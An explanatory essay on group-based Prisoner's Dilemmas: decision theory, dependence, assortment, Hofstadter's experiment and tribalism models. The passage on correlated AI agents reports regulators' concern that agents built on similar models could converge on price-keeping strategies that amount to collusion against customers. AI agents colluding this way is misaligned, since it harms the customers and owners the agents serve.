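# The Prisoner's Dilemma Between Groups: How Shared Identity Correlates Choices and Produces Cooperation

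## The Prisoner's Dilemma between and within groups

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. In versions with groups, the players belong to tribes that distrust each other, and each player can see which tribe the other comes from. People in such settings tend to cooperate with members of their own tribe and defect against members of the other. There is no standard "tribal Prisoner's Dilemma", but several fields have built their own versions. The puzzle in all of them is why group membership should make anyone cooperate when defecting still earns more.

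Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the Rand Corporation in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the prison story to explain the idea to psychologists at Stanford. In it, two suspects sit in separate cells, and each may confess (defect) or stay silent (cooperate). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), John Nash told Flood and Dresher that their players' frequent cooperation over the hundred rounds did not show cooperation to be rational in a single round. Repetition lets players punish and reward each other, which they cannot do in a one-shot game.

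In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested large language models on the game with a convenient set of payoffs. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 3 and cooperating earns 2. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, and players need to know only their own payoffs to work this out. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

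The same numbers describe an exchange of gifts. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would rather have the other's. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If both give their caps, each has 2. If both keep them, each has 1. If only one gives, the giver has 0 and the other has 3. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, split the game this way, with each player either taking 1 for themselves or giving 2 to the other.

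Biologists usually write the game in terms of a cost *c* and a larger benefit *b*. A cooperator gives up *c* so that the other player receives *b*, and a defector does nothing. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) gives the payoffs as *b* for a lone defector, *b* − *c* for each player when both cooperate, 0 for each when both defect, and −*c* for a lone cooperator. If *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and each player starts with one unit, the payoffs are again 3, 2, 1 and 0. A Prisoner's Dilemma only requires the four payoffs to come in that order, so many versions cannot be written in terms of a single cost and benefit. In those that can, defecting earns exactly *c* more than cooperating (1 in this example), whatever the partner does.

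### Two tribes and one policy

Everett, Faber and Crockett (2015), in *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, define an in-group as a social group to which a person belongs and an out-group as one to which that person does not belong. Even random assignment to a group may be enough to change how people treat each other. Players tell the two groups apart by a label, which biologists call a tag, such as a badge, an accent, a surname or the name of a software product. A label may or may not correlate with a real similarity in how its bearers make decisions.

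Suppose there are two tribes, and every player follows the policy "cooperate with my own tribe, defect against the other". A player's payoff then depends on whether they meet someone from their own tribe or the other.

| Partner | Player earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Own tribe, same policy | 2 | 2 |
| Other tribe, same policy | 1 | 1 |
| Other tribe, cooperates with everyone | 3 | 0 |
| Own tribe, defects against everyone | 0 | 3 |

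If half of a player's meetings are with their own tribe, the player earns an average of 1.5 per meeting under the policy. That is more than the 1 everyone would earn if nobody cooperated, but less than the 2 everyone would earn if the tribes dropped the distinction. If only one tribe drops it, its members earn 0 at every meeting with outsiders, who earn 3. The two tribes therefore face the same dilemma as two individuals, except that each tribe chooses a rule for treating outsiders instead of a single move.

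A player can also exploit the policy from within by carrying the tribe's label, accepting cooperation from members and defecting against everybody. If half of this player's meetings are inside the tribe, they average 2, while loyal members average 1.5. Oesterheld and colleagues formalize this point with a game in which each player picks a tag from 1 to 100 and a rule for how to act on the other player's tag. In every Nash equilibrium of that game, both players always defect, because the choice of tag doesn't restrict the choice of rule, so a defector can use any tag. But a signal that reflects the other player's actual decision rule can support cooperation between two self-interested players.

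The Intergroup Prisoner's Dilemma of Bornstein and Ben-Yossef, which Everett and colleagues describe, has different incentives from the pairwise game. Two groups of three face each other. A player who contributes two units to their group's pool gives one unit to each member, including themselves, and takes one unit from each outsider. The contributor ends up one unit poorer, their group receives three units for the two contributed, and the two groups combined lose. Because a contribution helps the player's own group and harms the other, it may express loyalty or hostility. In the pairwise game, a gift to a fellow member takes nothing from outsiders.

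### Expected cooperation and dependence

Trust, the expectation that other members will cooperate, does not explain why a player who cares only about their own payoff in a single game would cooperate within a group. Suppose the partner will cooperate with probability 0.9 whatever the player does. Defecting then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and cooperating has one of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Greater trust raises the expected payoff of both choices by the same amount, so defecting is better by 1 at any level of trust.

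The calculation changes only if the partner's probability of cooperating differs depending on whether the player cooperates or defects. This difference, called dependence, is the probability that the partner cooperates given that the player cooperates, minus the probability given that the player defects.

| Other's chance of cooperating if the player cooperates | If the player defects | Dependence | Cooperating earns | Defecting earns |
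|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

A cooperator can expect 1.8 in both middle rows, but cooperating earns more in one and defecting earns more in the other. In the last row the partner is far less dependable than in the second, yet cooperating earns more because dependence is above one half, the break-even point for these payoffs. Either trust or dependence can therefore be high while the other is low. A selfish player can exploit a loyal tribe whose members would cooperate whatever the player does, but might have a reason to cooperate with a distrusted outsider who happens to think the same way.

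A selfish case for cooperating in a true one-shot game requires the players' choices to be dependent, but philosophers disagree about whether dependence is ever enough. One player's choice cannot cause the other's in this game, so any dependence must come from something they share, such as a common upbringing or a common program. Evidential decision theory judges a choice by what one should expect given that one makes it, so it uses the two different probabilities in the table. Causal decision theory judges a choice only by what it brings about. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, when the two moves are causally independent, causal decision theory replaces both probabilities with a single one, the plain probability that the other player cooperates. This restores the gap of 1 in favour of defecting, even against an exact replica.

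### Rival explanations

Members of a tribe may cooperate for reasons unrelated to dependence. There are five competing explanations, and they make different predictions about what happens when circumstances change.

- Dependence between choices: a player takes their own choice as a sign of what a like-minded member will choose. The motive should disappear once the player learns what the partner has already done.
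- Assortment: cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors do, so that cooperation can spread through a population without any player reasoning about it.
- Care for members: a player puts some value on a fellow member's payoff. Cooperating gives 2 at a cost of 1, so it is worthwhile for anyone who values a member's gain at more than half their own, even if the partner is certain to defect.
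- Expected reciprocity or reputation: a player cooperates now for the sake of better treatment later, from this partner or from others who hear of it. A game that is anonymous and truly final removes the motive.
- Conformity to a norm: a player follows a rule, often copied from others, that members help each other. Behaviour should then follow the rule, even where the payoffs or the likeness between the players point elsewhere.

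The rate of in-group cooperation alone is consistent with all five explanations. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) offers the first, that players with shared beliefs and a common identity are more likely to be in symmetrical positions and can expect to choose alike. This would account for the greater cooperation that experimenters see within groups, but so would affection or the hope of getting something in return. Real twins cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma more often than strangers do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia finds no suggestion in that research that they cooperate because they reason about their likeness.

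Psychologists tend to divide the field differently. Everett and colleagues separate preferences (how much a person values group members' welfare) from beliefs (what the person expects members to do), and note that either or both can lead to cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under beliefs, they include the reasoning that it makes sense to cooperate if the other player is likely to cooperate. The arithmetic above shows that this reasoning needs another premise. The player might dislike taking advantage of someone, expect to be repaid, or regard the two choices as dependent. Measuring only what people expect of their partners cannot distinguish between these premises. The dictator game, in which one person divides a sum and the other must accept the division, better isolates care because the recipient has no move to predict.

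Reciprocity can look much like dependence. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a repeated game in which the players see only whether they have made the same move in every round so far. Both can then sustain cooperation with the rule "cooperate if we have always matched, otherwise defect". An observer would see players who cooperate with those who act like them. But the threat of defection in later rounds is what keeps them cooperating, so the cooperation would collapse in a game played once.

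Reputation alone does not explain why people favour their own group, because it can also support cooperation with outsiders. Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, modelled players who track members of their own group individually but give all outsiders one shared reputation. When players judged dealings within and between groups by the same norm, only full cooperation, both within and across groups, survived. Reputation produces favouritism only with an added condition, such as different norms for judging the two kinds of dealings.

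Unlike the other four, assortment need not be anyone's motive. In evolutionary models, payoffs determine which strategies become more common, and a strategy does well if its bearers meet the right partners. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) identifies this correlated interaction between strategies as the key to how altruism can evolve in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Assortment has the same form as dependence but uses population frequencies instead of one player's probabilities. A high value does not give any individual member evidence about which strategy they would meet if they chose differently.

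### Players that run on the same model

Among people, a partner who is sure to decide as you do is mostly a thought experiment. But Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) observe in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that copying is normal for programs, so an AI agent acting for one person may well face a copy or near-copy acting for another. Kundu and colleagues note that agents may also share a design, run on the same language model, or behave alike because their models learned from overlapping data, and that this becomes more likely as users choose the few most capable models. They argue that in such an economy, nobody should assume that two agents decide independently.

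Regulators and risk analysts treat this correlation between similar agents as a hazard. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "model monoculture" as a risk factor wherever agents share a base model, a training heritage or a prompt, because they will also share blind spots. An ECB press release, *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), names model uniformity among five features of AI that might significantly amplify risks to the financial system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) raises the possibility that rival firms' agents, built on similar models, will converge on similar strategies without any agreement between them. If those strategies keep prices high, customers will experience the agents' cooperation as collusion.

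Sharing a model does not by itself determine how much two agents' choices depend on each other. Kundu and colleagues note that language-model agents are exact copies only if they have the same base model, quantization (the numerical precision of the stored weights), surrounding software and instructions. Two companies' negotiating agents could easily match on the first three but have different instructions from their owners.

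## What reasoning about a single game shows

### The threshold for cooperating

Suppose a partner cooperates with probability *x* if the player cooperates and with probability *y* if the player defects. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating earns 2*x* on average and defecting earns 3*y* + (1 − *y*), or 1 + 2*y*. So cooperating earns more if and only if *x* − *y*, the dependence between the two choices, is above 1/2.

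With a cost *c* and a benefit *b*, the two averages are *bx* − *c* and *by*, and the threshold becomes *c*/*b*. If the benefit is ten times the cost, the threshold for dependence is only 0.1. If the benefit barely exceeds the cost, the partner must be nearly a copy of the player. A player who follows this rule is using evidential decision theory.

### Replicas and superrational players

An exact replica is the simplest partner to reason about. Here *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, so the player earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that much rougher replicas raise the same question, which philosophers had already been debating as Newcomb's problem.

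In Newcomb's problem, a person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it expected the person to leave the thousand, and nothing otherwise. Lewis's prisoners are in the same position. Each may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other leaves their thousand. The surest way to predict a person's choice would be to watch a replica of them in the same predicament, and a fellow prisoner is a rough replica who is already in it.

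Lewis calculated how reliably the replica must match the player's choice for evidential reasoning to favour cooperating. The average of two probabilities, that the partner will cooperate if the player does and that the partner will defect if the player does, must exceed (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With Lewis's stakes, that threshold is 0.5005. This is the same condition as before, since the average equals (1 + *x* − *y*)/2 and *r* is the cost divided by the benefit. Lewis's stakes make it easy to meet, but with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the average must exceed 0.75. Evidential reasoning would therefore favour cooperating with a partner who matches the player's choice 60% of the time in Lewis's version, but not in this game.

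*Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter, 1985) describes how Hofstadter tried the argument on twenty friends in 1983. He wrote to ask each for a single move, which would count against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would collect $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected.

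Hofstadter's argument for cooperating starts from the idea that every rational person must accept a valid argument. Two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, however far apart they live. If reasoning alone determines what to do in the game, all twenty players must reach the same answer, so each only has to decide whether they would prefer everyone to cooperate or everyone to defect. He called players superrational if they reason this way, rely on the others to do so, rely on the others to rely on it, and so on.

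Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated. The defectors received $43 each and the cooperators $15. One cooperator had tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in print as a defector. The most instructive reply came from a friend who noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time and assumed he was typical. He accurately predicted six or seven cooperators, then defected to profit from them. He had used his own inclination as evidence of how many people would cooperate, but then he treated that number as fixed and stopped treating his own choice as evidence of what the others would do.

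Hofstadter's payoffs also have no single threshold, because they do not split into one cost and one benefit. The dependence has to exceed (1 + *y*)/3, which is one third for a player who could expect only defection after defecting and rises towards one half as *y* increases.

### The causal reply

Lewis would have defected no matter how alike the two prisoners were. Whether or not the other prisoner leaves their thousand dollars, a prisoner who takes their own ends up a thousand dollars richer than if they had left it.

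Hofstadter put this objection in its most concrete form, with the other players' answers in sealed envelopes on the table. He again replied with arithmetic. Someone who corrects their answer from 49 to 39 changes their mind about what the other envelopes contain, without imagining that the correction altered the answers inside. A player who moves from defecting to cooperating should change their mind about the envelopes in the same way. A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still ask why a player should give up the higher payoff from defecting to get better news about the envelopes.

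Leslie (1991) imagined having an exact double in another half of the universe. If Leslie wanted a bird killed there, throwing a stone here would be enough, since the double could not fail to throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as true causation for getting things done. The argument depends heavily on the double being unable to act differently. Members of a tribe only tend to choose alike, so one member's choice doesn't guarantee another's.

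Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, dispute a different step. Game theorists usually infer that two choices are probabilistically independent because they are causally independent. Spohn and colleagues call this a fallacy, because a common cause can link two choices that do not affect each other. The two prisoners may have spent years committing crimes together, and that history still shapes their beliefs when they are in separate cells. A dependency equilibrium is a pattern of beliefs in which no player could raise their expected payoff by switching moves, where the expected payoff of each move takes into account what that move indicates about the other players' choices. Mutual cooperation satisfies this definition if both players think, whether or not they are right, that a defection would come with a defection from the other side.

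Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends the causal view and calculates how much evidence one ordinary person's choice gives about another's. In Neal's example, two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, have each arranged a payment of $1 million to the other, and each can divert $1,000 to herself instead. Alice considers herself typical of embezzlers but does not know what fraction of them would cooperate. If she cooperates, she should slightly raise her estimate of that fraction, and so of the chance that Sue cooperates. If her knowledge is equivalent to having watched 2*a* people in this position, half of whom cooperated, then her probability that Sue cooperates is 1/(2*a* + 1) higher if she cooperates herself than if she does not. At Neal's stakes, evidential theory recommends cooperating when this difference is above 0.001, which it is unless Alice has the equivalent of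 about a thousand observations or more.

The same formula gives a very different result for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A player who initially considers every possible fraction equally likely (*a* = 1) has a dependence of 1/3, which is too low to justify cooperating. Being a typical person who knows nothing about other people is therefore not enough. Neal thinks Alice should defect even at the higher stakes, since her choice doesn't affect the fraction. He suspects that people uneasy about this are reacting morally to two characters who, by assumption, care only about money.

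Philosophers have not settled the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that each view still has committed supporters, despite increasingly sophisticated formal treatments. A causal theorist would reject everything that evidential theory recommends below.

### Two tribes, with and without labels

Suppose a player estimates dependence at 0.8 with members of their own tribe and 0.1 with members of the other tribe. Cooperating instead of defecting changes the player's expected payoff by twice the dependence, minus 1.

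| Partner | Dependence | Change in expected payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Own tribe | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Other tribe | 0.1 | −0.8 |

A player who can see labels cooperates with their own tribe and defects against the other, without affection for one or hostility to the other. Without labels, the player has to choose one move for everybody. If *p* is the chance of meeting a member of their own tribe, the average dependence is 0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), which exceeds 1/2 when *p* is greater than 4/7, or about 57%.

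Hiding the labels can help or hurt. If three quarters of meetings are within the tribe, players without labels cooperate with everyone and earn 2 each, whereas players with labels would average 1.75. If only half of meetings are within the tribe, players without labels defect against everyone and earn 1, and labels would have raised that to 1.5. (Both comparisons assume that all players have these estimates and act on them.)

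The tribal pattern also depends on the stakes. If the benefit is more than ten times the cost, the threshold falls below 0.1 and the player cooperates with outsiders too. If the benefit is less than 1.25 times the cost, the player defects even against fellow members. A person who just disliked the other tribe would have no particular reason to change their behaviour at those two points. If some of the people who carry the tribe's label would defect whatever the player did, they lower the average dependence, and the player stops cooperating with people who carry the label once more than three in eight of them are fakes.

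*Evidential Equilibria* (2015) defines someone as a member of a player's in-group if the player's beliefs about that person's move vary with the player's own choice, and as an out-group member otherwise. By this definition, a causal reasoner treats everyone, including family, as an out-group. The definition is useful because it separates the group that matters for the player's calculation from the group that shares a label. But it cannot explain why people who share a label would be an in-group in this sense. The paper also treats reasoning from one's own choice to other people's as a heuristic or bias, not a valid inference.

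Labels can also change what players expect without creating any dependence. Weber's *Coarse Agents and Intergroup Phenomena* (2026) proposes a model in which people judge partners from their own group individually but judge every outsider by the average behaviour of the outsider's group. A player considering a different move holds these expectations fixed. The expectations matter a great deal in games where the best move depends on what the partner is likely to do, such as deciding how much effort to put into a joint task. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better at any level of trust, so Weber's players would defect against both groups.

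### Screening off

Suppose there are two tribes of equal size, and everyone plays only with members of their own tribe. Each person decides independently, cooperating with probability 0.9 in tribe A and 0.1 in tribe B. Nine in ten cooperators come from tribe A, so a cooperator's partner cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Nine in ten defectors come from tribe B, so a defector's partner cooperates with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

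| | Partner cooperates with a cooperator | Partner cooperates with a defector | Dependence | Cooperators earn | Defectors earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tribes pooled | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 1.64 | 1.36 |
| Tribe A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Tribe B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Cooperators do better on average across the whole population only because most of them live in the tribe where partners cooperate more often. Within each tribe, defectors do better by 1. Partners' choices are no longer correlated once we account for tribe, which is to say that tribe membership screens off the correlation.

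Anyone who knows their tribe and its habits should therefore ignore the 0.64. A member of tribe A who defects is still in tribe A and still has a partner who cooperates nine times in ten. Evidential and causal theory agree here. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the evidential reasoner conditions on what they have observed as well as on their decision. The paper suggests estimating a decision's value by watching similar agents in the same situation and recording what they observed, did and received. A record that left out the tribes would give 1.64 against 1.36 and mislead every reader who knew their own tribe.

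The two theories disagree about what someone who doesn't know their tribe should do. For that person, cooperating is evidence of belonging to tribe A, where partners are more likely to cooperate. Evidential theory recommends cooperating, because the dependence of 0.64 is above the threshold. Causal theory recommends defecting, because acting like a member of a tribe doesn't make someone a member. The theories agree once the person is fairly sure of their tribe. Someone who is 90% sure of being in tribe A has a dependence of about 0.39, which is below the threshold, so both theories recommend defecting.

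Neal uses an example with this structure to challenge the popular argument that cooperators end up richer. If employers hire pairs of embezzlers at random from a single population, the cooperators end up $1,000 poorer on average. They can end up richer only if there are several groups with different rates of cooperation and everyone's partner comes from their own group. Even then, Neal says, they are richer because of the group they belong to, which they did not choose.

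This is a serious problem for the idea that shared identity gives members a selfish reason to cooperate. People usually know which tribe they belong to. If the tribe affects choices only by giving its members a known tendency, a player who knows the tribe learns nothing more about another member's choice from their own. The 0.8 in the earlier example has to come from something members share but don't yet know.

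The tickle defence is an argument with the same structure, applied to individuals. If a shared cause works by giving both players an urge to defect, a player who has noticed the urge already has all the evidence about the partner's choice, and acting on the urge adds none. Neal quotes a reply by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory, that the players may share a way of deliberating instead of an urge. A player could then know all their own beliefs, desires and passing inclinations and still have to finish deliberating to find out what they will decide. Until then, either decision would be a sign of what the partner decides. The reply works best for players who have never met the problem before, because in a tribe with a settled custom of cooperating, the result of the deliberation is already known.

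### Likeness across the tribal border

If the dependence comes from a shared way of thinking, it could also hold between tribes. Two tribes that distrust each other face the same payoffs. A member of one who considers the rule "cooperate with us, defect against them" can see that a member of the other is considering the same rule with the tribes reversed. If both reason alike, they will either both keep the rule and earn 1 each when they meet, or both drop it and earn 2 each. Hofstadter opened his essays by complaining about belief systems "so similar as to be nearly interchangeable" whose followers could not see the symmetry. His main example was the hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union.

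The first reply is that the tribes may reason differently. If the outsiders are all causal theorists, they will defect whatever anyone else decides, and dependence on them is zero. In a mixed tribe, dependence comes from the members who would decide exactly as the player does. If everyone else in it decides independently, those members must make up more than half of the tribe for the calculation to favor cooperation. Lewis noted that partners can also be alike because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. Two tribes with the same bad habits are therefore alike in the way the calculation requires, and a reasoner who hopes for a rational partner may be hoping for the wrong thing.

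The tribes might instead reason in the same way from different starting beliefs. Each superrational player has to rely on the others relying on them, and distrust undermines this. Hofstadter described how quickly this can happen in a related game. Twenty people each get $1,000 if nobody pushes a button. If anyone does, those who pushed get $100 and the rest get nothing. A player who feels a slight doubt realizes that the others, being similar, probably feel it too. Their similarity therefore strengthens the doubt, and the others realize this as well, until everyone pushes. Two equally suspicious tribes could reason their way to mutual defection in the same way.

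The remaining reply appeals to evidence that players have already seen. A player who has watched outsiders defect for years learns little about them from one more choice of their own. In Neal's model, dependence starts at 1/3 for a player with no information and falls to 1/11 after eight observations, whichever way those eight people chose. But people have usually seen far more of their own tribe than of the other, so by this argument they should learn less from their own choice about fellow members than about outsiders. Prior experience can explain why someone expects outsiders to defect, but it does not easily explain why dependence would be higher within the tribe.

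A better answer is that people's choices are correlated when the same trait drives them, whether or not those people belong to the same tribe. In Neal's example, tolerance makes people liberal and conscientiousness makes them conservative. One voter has both traits but is liberal because tolerance has won out. Conscientiousness, however, determines whether people vote, so this voter's decision to turn out is evidence that other conscientious people will too, and most of them support the opponent. Under evidential theory, this liberal should therefore stay at home. Neal finds this reasoning bizarre and counts it against the theory. Causal theory would probably also recommend staying at home, but only because voting takes effort and has a very small expected benefit. An evidential theorist could accept the reasoning and conclude that the voter belongs to one tribe when choosing a candidate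 and to another when deciding whether to vote.

So the symmetry objection defeats the view that sharing a label is enough to make people reason alike. A defender of the tribal pattern has to name something that members share and outsiders lack, that affects this particular choice, and that members do not already know about themselves. A shared upbringing or a shared program might qualify.

### Cooperation without evidential reasoning

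Causal theorists can also recommend cooperating within a tribe if the game differs from how it appears, for example because the player cares about the partner. Caring is enough by itself if *k*, the weight the player puts on the partner's payoff, is above 1/2. An evidential reasoner can also combine partial care with partial dependence, and should cooperate, roughly, if *k* and the dependence *d* add up to more than 1/2. This rule is slightly too generous, because a caring player also minds that cooperating lowers the partner's own payoff. The exact condition is *d* + *k* − *kd*/2 > 1/2. If *d* and *k* are both 0.3, the left side is 0.555, so the player cooperates even though neither motive would be enough alone. An experimenter who tested for one motive at a time might conclude that neither could explain the player's choice.

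Players may also think that their partner can detect a change of plan. Halpern and Pass call a player translucent if others may detect such a change before choosing their own actions. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2018) builds on this idea. Suppose a player intends to cooperate and thinks the partner will cooperate with probability β. If the player switches to defecting, the partner notices with probability α and defects too. Cooperating earns β*b* − *c* on average. After a switch, the partner's chance of cooperating drops to (1 − α)β, so defecting earns (1 − α)β*b* on average. Cooperating is at least as good if and only if αβ*b* ≥ *c*.

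The product αβ is the difference that the player's choice makes to the partner's chance of cooperating, so the dependence threshold applies again. Here the dependence is causal, since the partner defects because of something the player let slip, and a causal theorist can take that into account. Trust, which made no difference when the partner's choice was fixed, now matters a lot. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a β of 0.9, the player should cooperate if the partner would detect a change of plan at least five times in nine. If β is below one half, even perfect transparency is not enough, because the partner is too unlikely to cooperate in the first place. Both α and β could easily depend on tribe, since people may read fellow members' faces and manners better and also expect more from them.

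Capraro and Halpern want to explain why people cooperate in anonymous experiments, where players sit at computers and cannot see each other's faces. They suggest that people carry over beliefs from daily life, where others often notice what they intend to do, and they concede that these beliefs are arguably out of place in a laboratory. As supporting evidence, they cite studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people more generous and less likely to litter. On this explanation, players cooperate because they misjudge the situation, and a player who understood the set-up perfectly would defect.

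Tribal altruism changes the payoffs. In *The Impact of Tribalism on Social Welfare*, Han, Soloviev and Wang (2019) replace each player's payoff in an ordinary game with the total payoff of that player's tribe. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between two members of the same tribe, both then value the outcome at 4 if they both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is always better. Against an outsider, the payoffs are unchanged and defecting is always better. Players therefore cooperate within their tribe and defect against outsiders, even though their choices are completely independent.

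Han and colleagues measure how much such loyalty can reduce total welfare. Their Price of Tribalism is the best total welfare a game allows divided by the total at the worst Nash equilibrium among tribal players. In one of their games, each player joins one of two cliques and benefits only from friendships within that clique, so everyone does best in a single clique. Suppose four players are split into two cliques of two, and each clique is also a tribe. Each player's friendship with their clique-mate is worth 1 to both of them, and each has one potential friend in the other clique, worth 2 to both. Each player now gets 1, for a total of 4, but would get 3 if they were all in one clique, for a total of 12.

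However, nobody moves. A player who switched cliques would gain 2 and lose 1, but the clique-mate left behind would also lose 1, so the tribe would gain nothing. A selfish player would switch anyway, ignoring the clique-mate's loss. A player who cared about everyone would also switch, because the new friend would gain 2. Only a tribal player stays, which leaves the total at a third of what it could be.

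That ratio of 3 is the worst possible in this game. At any equilibrium, the friendships a player misses are worth no more to them than what they and their fellow members would lose if the player moved. Adding this up over all players counts each existing friendship at most twice, so the missed friendships are worth at most twice the existing ones. The worst ratio is 2 for purely selfish players and for universal altruists. Tribes also have the worst ratio for traffic on a shared network, where Han and colleagues found 5/2 for selfish players, 3 for universal altruists and 4 for tribes. In the pairwise Prisoner's Dilemma, however, tribal altruists cooperate within their group and do no worse than selfish players with outsiders, so tribalism never lowers the total below what selfish players would produce.

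### The missing number

All of these calculations take the dependence between the players' choices as given. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) points out that a formal evidential procedure could not choose a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma without explicit probabilities for the possible common causes, such as a college course in decision theory or a briefing just before the game. Reasoning about the payoffs cannot supply those probabilities.

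Hofstadter's letter shows the risk of assuming that similar players will choose alike. He chose friends for their intelligence, gave them all the same problem and expected them to reason their way to cooperation, but fourteen defected and only six cooperated. To measure the dependence between players' choices, a researcher would need many pairs of players, a record of what each player knew beforehand, and a count of how often their choices matched beyond what that knowledge predicted. People rarely face the same decision twice in the same state of mind, so this record is hard to collect. With a computer program, a researcher can restore the starting state and run the decision again.

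## Models of populations with group labels

In a population model, players inherit or copy successful strategies instead of choosing their own. The modeller therefore needs to know only how often each strategy meets the others, not what players believe about their partners.

### How assortment lets cooperation spread

Cooperators earn more than defectors if and only if the assortment, *x* − *y*, is above *c*/*b*, where *x* is how often a cooperator's partner cooperates and *y* is how often a defector's partner does. The same threshold applies to an evidential reasoner in a single game.

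If players meet at random, *x* and *y* both equal the share of cooperators in the population, so assortment is zero and cooperation dies out. If instead 60% of meetings are between players with the same strategy and the rest are random, assortment is 0.6. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/2, so cooperators earn 0.2 more than defectors whether they make up 1% of the population or 99%. If players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, cooperators grow from 1% to half of the population in under 30 generations and then replace the defectors.

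Skyrms argued in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that evidential decision theory is the right framework for this kind of calculation. The theory, as set out in Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, weights each possible result of a choice by its probability given that choice. Likewise, a biologist calculating a strategy's average success must weight the payoff from each kind of partner by the probability of meeting that kind given the strategy. These probabilities match the population shares only when pairing is random. When pairing is not random, a strategy that does worse than its rival against every kind of partner can still take over if it meets partners who give it high payoffs often enough.

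A causal decision theorist can accept this, because nobody in the model cooperates to get a better partner. In the earlier example of two tribes that play only among themselves, the pooled figure of 0.64 didn't help anyone who knew their tribe, but it correctly implies that cooperators will outbreed defectors in the next generation. Defectors would still become more common within each tribe, so cooperators would keep their overall advantage only while something kept the tribes different.

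The best-known version of the condition is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed to explain altruism between relatives. Under this rule, altruism can spread if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, derives the rule from Jeffrey's formula and shows that relatedness in it is *x* − *y*. In one of Hamilton's examples, siblings play for 4, 3, 2 and 1, which are the usual payoffs with one added to each. If cooperation comes from a rare dominant gene, a cooperator's sibling cooperates half the time and a defector's sibling almost never does. Cooperators then average 2, halfway between 3 and 1, and defectors also get 2, so siblings are exactly at the threshold.

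Hamilton also described a shortcut that adds a fraction of the partner's payoff to the player's own, as though siblings cared about each other. It gives the right answer for these siblings, but Skyrms shows that it can fail. Suppose clones play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 3, 2 and 1. If each clone counts the other's payoff in full, defecting against a cooperator is worth 8 and mutual cooperation only 6, so defection seems better when most players cooperate. But clones only meet their own type, so cooperators get 3 and defectors get 2. Caring about partners and meeting one's own kind are therefore different explanations of cooperation, even in games where both lead to the same threshold.

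Hamilton thought it made no difference why altruists ended up together. They might be relatives, they might recognize each other, or the same gene might affect both their altruism and their choice of habitat. Labels let players recognize each other, and they can work even if players meet at random, because a player can help only partners with the right label.

### Helping those with similar labels

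*Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity* (Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod, 2001) simulates 100 agents, each with a tolerance and a label between 0 and 1. An agent helps another if their labels differ by no more than the helper's tolerance. Helping lowers the helper's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. In each generation, every agent has three chances to help a randomly chosen agent. It then compares its score with that of another random agent, and whichever scored higher leaves a child. The child has a 10% chance of getting a new random label and a 10% chance of a small change in tolerance. Agents have no memory, and helping someone does not make an agent more likely to receive help.

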